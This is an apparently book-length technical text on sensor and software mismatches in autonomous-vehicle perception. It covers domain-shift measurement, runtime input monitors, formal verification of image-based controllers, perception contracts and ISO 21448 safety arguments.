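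The method improved the labelling of points by 7 to 8% for networks trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, or the other way round, but transfers to or from KITTI became slightly worse than with ordinary training. A manufacturer whose lidar differs from those used for these three datasets could not tell from these results whether the method would help.

Training with labelled data from the new vehicle, as in the joint training by Tanaka and colleagues, is more reliable, but a test on that vehicle then no longer involves an unknown sensor. To find out whether broad training prepares a network for an unknown sensor, engineers have to leave at least one sensor out of the training entirely and test on it.

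## Measuring a mismatch and detecting it in operation

A network may score lower on a sensor left out of its training because the sensor's data lacks information the task needs, or because the data is unfamiliar to the network. To tell these causes apart, engineers need a second network trained on that sensor.

### Four scores from two sensors

The smallest complete test uses two sensors, A and B, and one network trained on each. Let S_AB be the score of the network trained on A and tested on B. If a manufacturer replaces A with B and keeps the old network, the loss is

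S_AA − S_AB = (S_AA − S_BB) + (S_BB − S_AB).

The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining, because B supplies poorer data. The second is the loss that retraining recovers. Richter and colleagues call it the training gap, and it measures the mismatch. In their results, performance drops by 25 points when going from 64 to 32 lidar beams. Retraining recovers 6 of those points, and the other 19 remain lost.

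Without S_BB, the result is ambiguous. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, confirms the day-to-night loss that Liu and colleagues found on BDD. But a detector trained on night images would also miss people whom the camera barely records, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the loss comes from darkness and how much from the detector's unfamiliarity with night images.

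All four scores should come from the same scenes. Suppose a network finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians with camera A and 880 with camera B. If the cameras recorded different pedestrians, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the 2-point gap could be chance. If both recorded the same pedestrians, engineers can count the disagreements. With 30 pedestrians found only through A and 10 only through B, the standard error is 0.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Engineers can also use the 40 disagreements (an instability of 4%) to identify which pedestrians to examine. The calculation counts each pedestrian once, even if the same person appears in ten frames.

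Two cameras cannot occupy the same spot on a moving car. Richter and colleagues alternated the positions of their lidars, which evens out the effect of position over many drives. In a laboratory, engineers can photograph a test chart with one camera after the other from the same mount and plot each pixel's value in the first camera against its value in the second. A straight line through the origin with a slope other than 1 indicates a different gain, and a curve indicates a different tone curve.

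### Distances between data sets

The four scores require labels and two trained networks. A statistical distance requires neither, so engineers can calculate one as soon as the first recordings from B arrive.

A widely used example is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of items within each data set with the similarity between the sets. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the definition as

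MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from the first distribution, P, and Y and Y′ from the second, Q. The function k, called a kernel, measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for very different ones. Many users set the width σ to the median distance between all pairs of items.

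Suppose engineers describe each picture only by its mean brightness. Camera A has produced pictures with brightness 100 and 110, and camera B with 130 and 140. The median distance between pictures is 25. The similarity within each set is 0.92, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.49, so MMD² = 0.92 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.49, or about 0.86. With only four pictures, this value means little. In practice, engineers take many pictures, then randomly shuffle them between the two sets and recalculate the MMD a thousand times. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as high as the original, the cameras differ.

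According to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), the true MMD with a kernel of this type is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In principle, it can therefore reveal any difference, but doing so may take an impractical number of images. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines how such tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. A Waymo image has 7.4 million dimensions, so it makes more sense to compare a few hundred features that a network extracts from each image.

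Engineers can also train a classifier to predict which camera took a picture, as the discriminator in CycleGAN does. On 2,000 new pictures, half from each camera, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 1.1 points, so 56% would be clear evidence of a difference. But if A recorded in one city and B in another, the classifier may rely on the streets to tell the pictures apart. Paired recordings remove this clue, and engineers can then search for the cause. If accuracy falls to 50% once they convert all pictures to greyscale, the difference was in the colours.

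### Large distances that do no harm

For a small change δ in the input, a network's output changes by approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ,

where the gradient ∇f(x) describes how strongly the output depends on each input value. A distance between data sets measures how large the changes are, but the loss also depends on their direction.

A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives 8 at the edge between the dark coat, at level 89, and the wall behind it, at level 97. If the new camera brightens every pixel by 50 levels, the MMD between the old and new pictures is large, but the filter still gives 8. If the new camera instead blurs the edge, so that 89, 89, 89, 97, 97 becomes 89, 91, 93, 95, 97, no pixel changes by more than 4 levels. But the filter's highest output falls from 8 to 2, and a later layer may no longer detect an edge.

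Earlier experiments contain real cases of both. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, a classifier could easily have distinguished images with a colour mosaic from those without, but detectors trained on either kind scored 0.79 on the other. The tiny network MCUNet, by contrast, lost more than 9 points when only the resizing method changed.

Detectors can amplify a small change because they work in stages. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes how a detector extracts features, proposes regions that may contain objects, and then classifies and refines those regions. If a slight shift stops the detector from proposing a pedestrian's region, the later stages cannot classify the pedestrian. A distance can therefore show that something has changed, but the four scores are needed to find out how much the change matters.

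### Simple checks on the vehicle

On the road there are no labels, so software cannot score the model's predictions, but it can check the input data for obvious faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A range check on air temperature would catch 68 °F misread as 68 °C, which is implausibly hot, but it would miss 40 °F misread as 40 °C, which is plausible in summer.

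The time stamps of a camera with ten frames per second should be 100 milliseconds apart, so a check on the frame rate reveals dropped images. A histogram check compares the share of pixels in each brightness range, pᵢ, with the share in the training data, qᵢ:

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It would catch the scaling error from the section on deployed software, which left no pixel with a value below 0. If half of the training pixels were below 0, d would be at least 0.5. To check calibration, software can project the lidar's object edges into the camera image and measure their distance from the nearest image edges. This would reveal the 17-pixel shift caused by a one-degree rotation error.

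Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a monitor of this simple type on detecting runways during aircraft landing. The monitor calculates an image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy, which is a measure of how evenly the pixel values are spread. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits at its extremes, for example the outer 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits.

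One monitor for a runway detector was tested on 2,212 synthetic images and on artificially degraded copies of them. With mild noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it rejected 19% of images and caught only 16% of the detector's errors, slightly fewer than the 19% that rejecting the same number of images at random would catch on average.

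### Detectors for unusual inputs

Four statistics describe very little of an image's content. Most out-of-distribution detectors instead use a neural network to compare an input with the training data.

One type relies on reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder E that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder D that rebuilds the image from the list. Engineers train it on ordinary images, and Houben and colleagues note that it then rebuilds outliers less accurately. The score is

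r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

According to Hodge and colleagues, this score is less accurate near the boundary of the training distribution, and adding a distance between the compressed representations helps. A change in the input path can also lower the score when it should raise it. If a scaling error halves the contrast of an image and the reconstruction errors shrink in proportion, r falls to a quarter of its value, so the faulty image appears more normal than a correct one. A minimum allowed value for r would catch this.

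Other detectors measure distance between features. The simplest of those that Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared calculates

c(x) = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖),

where f is the image's feature vector and f̄ the average over the training images. The result is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction and lower if they do not. A single average describes training data poorly if they contain several groups, such as city and motorway scenes. More elaborate methods therefore estimate how densely the training features cover each region. One of them, a normalizing flow, learns a reversible mapping from the features to a standard bell-curve distribution, where the density is easy to calculate.

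Detectors based on output confidence need no extra network. They raise an alarm if the highest class probability is low or the entropy of the probabilities is high. The energy score, a related method, uses the network's raw outputs, from which the probabilities are calculated.

Keser and colleagues compared such methods using a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table shows the percentage of unusual images that each method missed when 5% of ordinary images caused a false alarm.

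| Method | Real obstacles on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Synthetic dense fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the outputs | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Entropy of the outputs | 88 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| Size of the gradients (GradNorm) | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Separate large network with normalizing flow | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

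A method that raised alarms at random would miss 95%, so the energy score did worse than chance here. The best method took its features from Grounding DINO, a network trained on large and varied image collections. It still missed 36% of images with thin synthetic fog and 35% of real rain scenes in another data set. It detected every image in a version of the synthetic rain test with drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that such networks may react more strongly to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the surroundings. If so, they would be useful for monitoring the input path, but none of the tests replaced a camera or altered the software.

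The monitor has to read the same array as the detector, or a second check has to compare their two inputs. Otherwise, if the monitor receives a correctly prepared image while the detector receives a wrongly scaled one, even a perfect monitor will not detect the fault.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

All of these detectors flag unfamiliar data, but the vehicle's safety depends on whether the model is wrong. Keser and colleagues also tested their best method on IDD, a collection of street scenes from India. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged practically all of the IDD images as unlike Cityscapes, but the segmentation network still reached a mean IoU of 43.6 out of 100 on them. Discarding the three quarters of the images that the method rated most unusual raised the score on the rest only to 49.4, so a vehicle that stopped for those images would gain little.

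Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector with two further monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits set for landing. The other records the range of the detector's final-layer values when it detects runways correctly in the training data, then rejects images whose values fall outside that range. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many images each monitor rejected and how many of those the detector had got wrong.

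| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% |
| Image statistics | 19% | 20% |
| Final-layer values | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is correct, but the gains of monitors that rejected images at random would also add up in this way. The first two monitors caught hardly more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. Only the third, which observes the detector itself, did clearly better, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection. With strong noise, even this monitor let through 94% of the errors. Combining the monitors lowered the share of wrong results among accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

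Conversely, a change can harm the model but look ordinary. Suppose the mean brightness of normal images varies around 110 with a standard deviation of 25, and a firmware update lowers every pixel value by 10%. The mean brightness of a typical image drops to 99, well within the usual range, so a check on single images passes it.

### Monitors trained on the model's failures

Engineers can predict errors more directly by training a monitor on examples of the model's successes and failures. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for this in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* and try it on a German speed-limit sign classifier that is 98% accurate on clean images.

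They first chose two disturbances, haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a fixed colour C, according to x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, so that ε = 0 leaves the image unchanged and ε = 1 would cover it completely. They combined five levels of haze with five of blur and applied the 25 combinations to 4,110 images, producing 102,750 degraded images. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 sets. They labelled the 15 sets with at least 70% accuracy as fit for normal operation, the seven between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower speed, and the three below 40% as requiring a stop or a handover to a person. Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from an image alone.

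This monitor chose the right label for 92% of test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always outputs "normal". The test was easier than real operation because the researchers degraded the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the same sign could appear in training with one level of haze and in the test with another. Each label also applies to a whole set of images. In a set that the classifier labels with 70% accuracy, the correct output is therefore "normal" even for the 30% of images that the classifier gets wrong. The procedure would still suit the input path well. Engineers could replace haze and blur with other tone curves, resizing methods and compression levels, and the monitor would learn which of them the model tolerates.

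*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) labels each image separately, as unsafe if the object detector YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it. The monitor condenses YOLOv8's internal features into 64 numbers, and does the same with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two results, using the same formula as c(x) above. Training on everyday photographs from COCO raises the similarity for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones.

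YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all test images, and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate. When three conventional out-of-distribution methods were used to select the images instead, it found only 65.1 to 65.5%. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a monitor ranks a random unsafe image as riskier than a random safe one, so 50% is chance. It was 92.9% for the new monitor and 52.5 to 54.3% for the other three.

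The three methods did not use failure labels in training, so the comparison partly measures the value of those labels. A version that used the same labels and both networks, but an ordinary output layer instead of the cosine similarity, reached 83.7%. Part of the improvement may also come from rejecting crowded scenes, where at least one miss is likely. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, mostly drawings and other artwork, that share averaged 34.2%, which contradicts the paper's concluding claim of 85% on unfamiliar material as well. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable computing time, which Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

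### How many alarms are real

A monitor with a good test score can still produce mostly false alarms, because faulty frames are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is mismatched, and a detector catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million frames, 1,000 are mismatched, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the other 999,000. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms are real, or 1.9%. In general, the share is

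πd/(πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of mismatched frames, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

At ten frames per second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 1% would produce 360. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which still leaves 34 false alarms an hour. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises frequent false alarms. They suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before raising an alarm, but they did not test this.

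Waiting for several flagged frames before reacting can greatly reduce false reactions. Suppose the vehicle reacts only if the detector flags at least five of the ten frames in a second. If false alarms occur independently in 5% of frames, they trigger a reaction in about 1 second out of 16,000, or less than once every four hours. A real mismatch that lasts the whole second is almost certain to trigger the reaction. Waiting can delay the reaction by up to about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

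Successive frames are seldom independent, though. If low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next hundred. In the extreme case, the 5% of flagged frames all belong to long episodes, and the rule is met for about 180 seconds in every hour, for example in nine episodes of 20 seconds. A common approximation for the number of independent frames that n correlated ones are worth is

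n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring frames. With ρ = 0.9, 100 frames are worth only about five.

Faults in the input path also persist, so they are easier to detect over a long period. The firmware update that darkened every image by 11 levels passed the check on single images. Averaged over 1,000 frames with ρ = 0.9, the brightness has a standard error of about 3.4 levels, and the shift begins to be detectable. A dull afternoon could cause the same shift, so it would be better to average over many drives or compare the car with others on the same road. Hodge and colleagues also recommend monitoring over several periods, because some changes are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, like the growth of plants around a farm robot.

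### After an alarm

The speed-sign monitor has three settings: normal operation, a lower top speed, and a stop or handover. Vardal and colleagues reason that a slower vehicle has more time to gather images before it must act. It also stops in a shorter distance. If the monitor takes one second to raise an alarm and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops within 28 metres from 50 km/h and within 13 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down is also a tolerable response to a false alarm, while an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

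Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop. If the monitor rejects the camera image during final approach, the aircraft needs another source of position data or has to break off the landing. Dario and colleagues consider the availability they achieved too low for safety-critical use.

Switching to another sensor works only if the same fault does not affect that sensor. A clock fault, for example, may affect both camera and lidar if they share a clock. The network must also work without the failed sensor's data. If engineers trained a fusion network only with both sensors present, an empty camera input is a mismatch, much like the holes in the robot arms' depth images. Engineers can avoid this by using a separate lidar detector or by switching off one sensor at random during training.

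The right response also depends on the cause. Hodge and colleagues note that a blurred road sign may call for different handling than a sign the model has never seen, and that engineers can respond to an alarm by retraining the model and the monitor and revising the safety case. Retraining would be the wrong remedy for an incorrect scale factor, and driving slowly would not help either, because the fault affects every frame at any speed. The vehicle should stop using that camera until the software is corrected. A replay test can then confirm the repair.

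## What formal verification proves about a model fed by sensors

A network that handles every test image correctly may still make an error on the next one. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including untested inputs. For a model on a vehicle, such a proof is useful only if the set contains the arrays that the vehicle's sensors and software produce.

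### Proofs about small changes to an array

The property that researchers most often prove is local robustness. For an image classifier f, an array x and a bound e, it means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e at every pixel i.

Every pixel may change at once, in any combination, as long as none changes by more than e.

Verification software, called a verifier, can prove this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. For example, the filter subtracts the coat's level, 89, from the wall's level, 97. If each may change by up to 2 levels, the coat lies between 87 and 91 and the wall between 95 and 99, so the filter's output lies between 4 and 12. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the original class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges often grow so wide that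 the proof fails even though the property holds. Complete verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, but they take much longer.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used typical bounds for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They set the bound e to 0.1 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and to 2/255, or two 8-bit levels, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The proof succeeded for 94.63% of the MNIST test images and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 ones, on networks with only four layers.

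A network can be locally robust at x even if its output f(x) is wrong. If it fails to detect the pedestrian in x, a robustness proof guarantees that it also fails to detect the pedestrian in every similar array the proof covers. Each proof also applies only to one stored image and arrays close to it, while a camera in use keeps producing new images.

The bound also applies only to the input array, not to the scene it depicts. The table shows how changes in the input path affect a pixel at the edge of the coat while the street stays the same. For the exposure changes, it assumes the tone curve from the section on cameras, with an exponent of 0.3.

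| Change | New level (originally 89) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Colour formula of another JPEG library | 88 to 90 | at most 1 |
| Video colour formula instead of the JPEG one | 85 | 4 |
| 26% more light (a third of a stop) | 95 | 6 |
| Image shifted by one pixel | 97 | 8 |
| Exposure time doubled | 110 | 21 |

A bound of two levels covers only the first change. A bound of 0.1, or about 25 levels, would cover all the changes at this pixel, but it would also allow the coat and the wall to have the same level. The set would then include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared, and a network that gave the same answer for all of them would be useless.

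The set therefore needs a different shape, not just a larger size. A longer exposure brightens all pixels together, whereas local robustness lets each pixel vary independently. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that bounds on pixel noise miss changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

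### When rounding breaks a proof

Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Two programs that add up the same products in a different order can therefore give slightly different scores.

Jia and Rinard used floating-point rounding error to find counterexamples to properties that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had reported as proven. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that the network was robust to small changes in it. They then had the verifier find an input within the allowed range of changes that came closest to changing the class, and altered its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the network, when run, assigned a different class.

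The experiment used 32 images from each of two collections and five ways of computing the same network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. It found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. The fastest method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These failures required a deliberate search, and the final alterations were about 20,000 times smaller than one 8-bit level. A vehicle would probably rarely encounter such an image by chance. A camera's exposure is far more likely to take an input outside the proven set than rounding is to cause an error inside it. But a result is not a proof if it has known counterexamples, and an attacker could also search for them.

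Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property for e = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing. A verifier can instead include the largest possible rounding error in its ranges, but the result then applies only to a particular way of computing the network.

They also suggest restricting intermediate values to multiples of one fixed step and weights to multiples of another, so that every exact result is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If this product is more than twice the largest rounding error, the software can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest multiple. On-board chips that calculate with integers can still round differently, as in Shin's comparison, so the verifier would have to model the rounding rule of the chip in use. A proof for the 32-bit network doesn't apply to its 8-bit version, which has different weights.

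### A generated camera in front of the network

Katz and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that generates an image from a few numbers, to represent the images a camera can produce. They placed it in front of the network under test and verified the two as a single network. The combined network takes the vehicle's position as input instead of pixels, so the verifier has only a few inputs to handle.

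Their case is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses the image from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator produces an image from the true p and θ and two other numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

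Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used these angles and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step. Under these equations, for example, an aircraft with a heading error of 2° drifts 17 centimetres sideways per second.

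They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

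Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof possible. The images were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, and a smaller network replaced the original generator. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after finding early on that extreme values often produced faulty images.

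They checked the generator by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. This check revealed that one version had failed because it produced only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using that version could have been mathematically correct while leaving out much of the runway. Even the better generator is unlikely to reproduce any real image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover any real images.

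Local robustness around each generated image could in principle close this gap, and Katz and colleagues list combining the two methods as future work. Recent generators are still too inaccurate for this. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error of 0.118 for its colour images of a road. This is at least 15 levels on either of the usual pixel scales (0 to 1 or −1 to 1), whereas a typical robustness bound is two levels.

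Their generator is still an improvement, because its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting instead of random numbers. The proof therefore covers a stated range of conditions, which engineers can compare with the ODD. These conditions may change freely from one time step to the next, so the proof also covers sequences in which the light changes more abruptly than it does in reality.

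Akinwande and colleagues applied their method to a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times per second. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Verification method and images | Proven safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Fan and Bak, grey | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
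| Akinwande and colleagues, grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The newer method decided every cell for grey images. Much of the gain came from also calculating backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it. A failed cell contains at least one starting state that ends in a collision. In some of these cells, the car may be too close and too fast for any controller to stop it. In the colour test, the software had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

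The colour test used a smaller network than the one the benchmark provides. In a separate comparison with a limit of 10 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a network with 98,000 parameters, but only 10 for one with 1.73 million. The larger network's average distance error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the smaller one. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one whose safety is easier to prove.

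All these images come from simulators, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces. A manufacturer that changed the camera would have to train a new generator and repeat the proof.

### Contracts for the estimate

A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the vehicle, the set of estimates that perception may output, so the proof can leave out the pixels. Engineers have to show that the real estimates always lie in this set (conformance) and that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever estimate from the set it receives (correctness).

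Suppose a car needs 45 metres to stop, and the contract allows the estimated distance to exceed the true one by at most 2 metres. If the controller brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 47 metres, the true distance is still at least 45, ignoring the distance travelled between two frames. This can be proved without modelling the camera or the network. If a lens with a shorter focal length makes every distance seem 25% longer, the car brakes at a true distance of 37.6 metres and cannot stop in time. The proof about the controller is still correct, but the estimates no longer meet the contract.

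Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied this approach to lane keeping in a simulator. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. For each small range of positions and headings, they fitted a typical estimate to at least 300 images. They calculated how far an estimate could deviate from the typical one before the controller would increase the car's tracking error, which combines position and heading error. They used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm that the controller never increases this error as long as the estimates stay within that limit.

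Hsieh and colleagues measured conformance rather than proving it. In several ranges, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates lay within the limit, but in others very few did. Some of the worst scores occurred near the lane centre, where the car is safest. When the car is perfectly centred, any wrong estimate increases its error from zero, so the permitted deviation there is zero. A low score can therefore reflect an overly strict requirement rather than dangerous perception. They also warn against reading a high score as the probability that the system is safe, because their test images may not represent the conditions of use.

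*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to an aircraft landing by camera in a simulator. Its algorithm removes lighting conditions until it can prove that the aircraft stays within the limits of the approach. The final contract covered 92.4% of the estimates in 40,000 samples. The aircraft stayed within the limits in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but violated them in eight of ten landings under removed conditions, which included glare from a low sun. The method thus identified bad conditions for this camera and network, even though the contract did not cover every estimate.

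A contract can also help during operation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract to get a set of possible true states from each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If an estimate of 47 metres could come from any distance between 43 and 49, the car behaves as if the obstacle were 43 metres away. In simulated cruise control with rain and fog, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios. The task took 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the reversed contract, which a network had learned from data, did not fully match the perception system's actual behaviour.

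### Inputs outside the proof

Both methods leave the same question open. If an input is "covered" when it lies in the set that the proof assumes, then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | covered) + P(not covered).

A sound proof rules out failure on the inputs it covers. A real input may still fall outside that set, and engineers can only estimate how likely that is from samples.

If the true share of uncovered inputs is q, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 and q = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. It would be lower for a larger q, so finding none in 3,000 samples supports an upper bound on q of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At this confidence level, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would need three million samples.

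If some samples are uncovered, engineers can use Hoeffding's inequality, as Li and colleagues do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true covered share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where p̂ is the covered share of the samples. For the landing contract, with δ = 0.1%, this gives 91.5%, so up to 8.5% of the estimates could be uncovered. Strictly, the formula requires fresh samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the samples it counts. With 40,000 of them, the difference is probably small.

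These shares apply to single frames. At ten frames per second, a share of 0.1% allows 36 uncovered frames an hour. The proof for a whole drive no longer applies once one frame is uncovered. An uncovered frame doesn't necessarily cause an accident, as the 30 successful landings show, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

The frames must also be independent, but consecutive video frames are not. At ten frames per second, a camera records 3,000 frames in five minutes, usually on one road in one kind of light. If the sun is behind the car all that time, the frames can't show whether a low sun ahead would push the estimates outside the contract. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, the approximation from the section on monitoring gives about 158 independent frames, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 1.9%. Even 1.9% is too low for conditions that stay the same throughout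 the recording. For those, the five minutes count as one sample, and one covered sample gives a bound of 95%. Engineers would do better to take one frame at random from each of 3,000 drives, chosen to represent the roads, weather and individual cameras in later use.

If the car completed 3,000 independent drives without a failure, engineers could claim a failure rate below about 0.1% per drive without a formal proof. The advantage of a contract is that they can check conformance to it on recordings made with a human driver, provided a more accurate sensor supplies the true distances. If they later change the controller, they have to repeat the proof of correctness, but the conformance samples remain valid as long as the car still meets the same situations. If they change the camera or firmware, they only have to collect new conformance samples.

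## The safety argument for the path from sensor to model

Replay tests, paired recordings and monitors each provide narrow evidence about a detector. A safety case has to connect this evidence to a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. It also has to state which camera and software the argument depends on, because a change to either can make the evidence irrelevant.

### From a mismatch to a hazard

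ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises a draft of the standard and contrasts it with the older ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

The standard describes a chain of cause and effect that leads to a hazard. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design, such as a detector's poor performance on dark images. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes the weakness and leads to a wrong output. The wrong output causes a hazard if the vehicle acts on it. The table applies this chain to three mismatches from earlier sections.

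| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Wrong output | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector learned from images with brightened shadows, but the camera delivers dark ones | Pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark wall | No box for the pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| The distance network assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but the camera has 800 | Pedestrian in the car's lane | 62.5 metres instead of 50 | The car brakes too late |
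| All sensor data reach the planner 100 milliseconds late | Oncoming car, with both cars at 15 m/s | The oncoming car appears 3 metres too far away | The car turns across its path |

A mismatch belongs in the first column, because the camera stays the same from street to street. How easily engineers find it depends on the triggering condition. A wrong focal length shows up with any pedestrian, so a short test drive should reveal it. Pedestrians in dark coats against a dark background are rarer. Suppose there are 100 such pedestrians among 10,000, and a new camera raises the number of them that the detector misses from 2 to 20. If nothing else changes, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.18 percentage points, although the detector misses these pedestrians ten times as often.

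Teams applying the two standards could both miss some mismatches. A wrong scaling factor is a programming error, so it belongs under ISO 26262. A new tone curve may work as the camera supplier intended, but a detector that performs poorly with it has an insufficiency under ISO 21448. If the camera team looks only for malfunctions and the detector team looks only for difficult street scenes, neither will examine the tone curve.

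In the process that Borg and colleagues describe, engineers test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter them. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the process. The search can reveal only failures that occur with the input path used for it. For example, a test fleet with the old camera can drive for a year without encountering a failure that occurs only with the new one.

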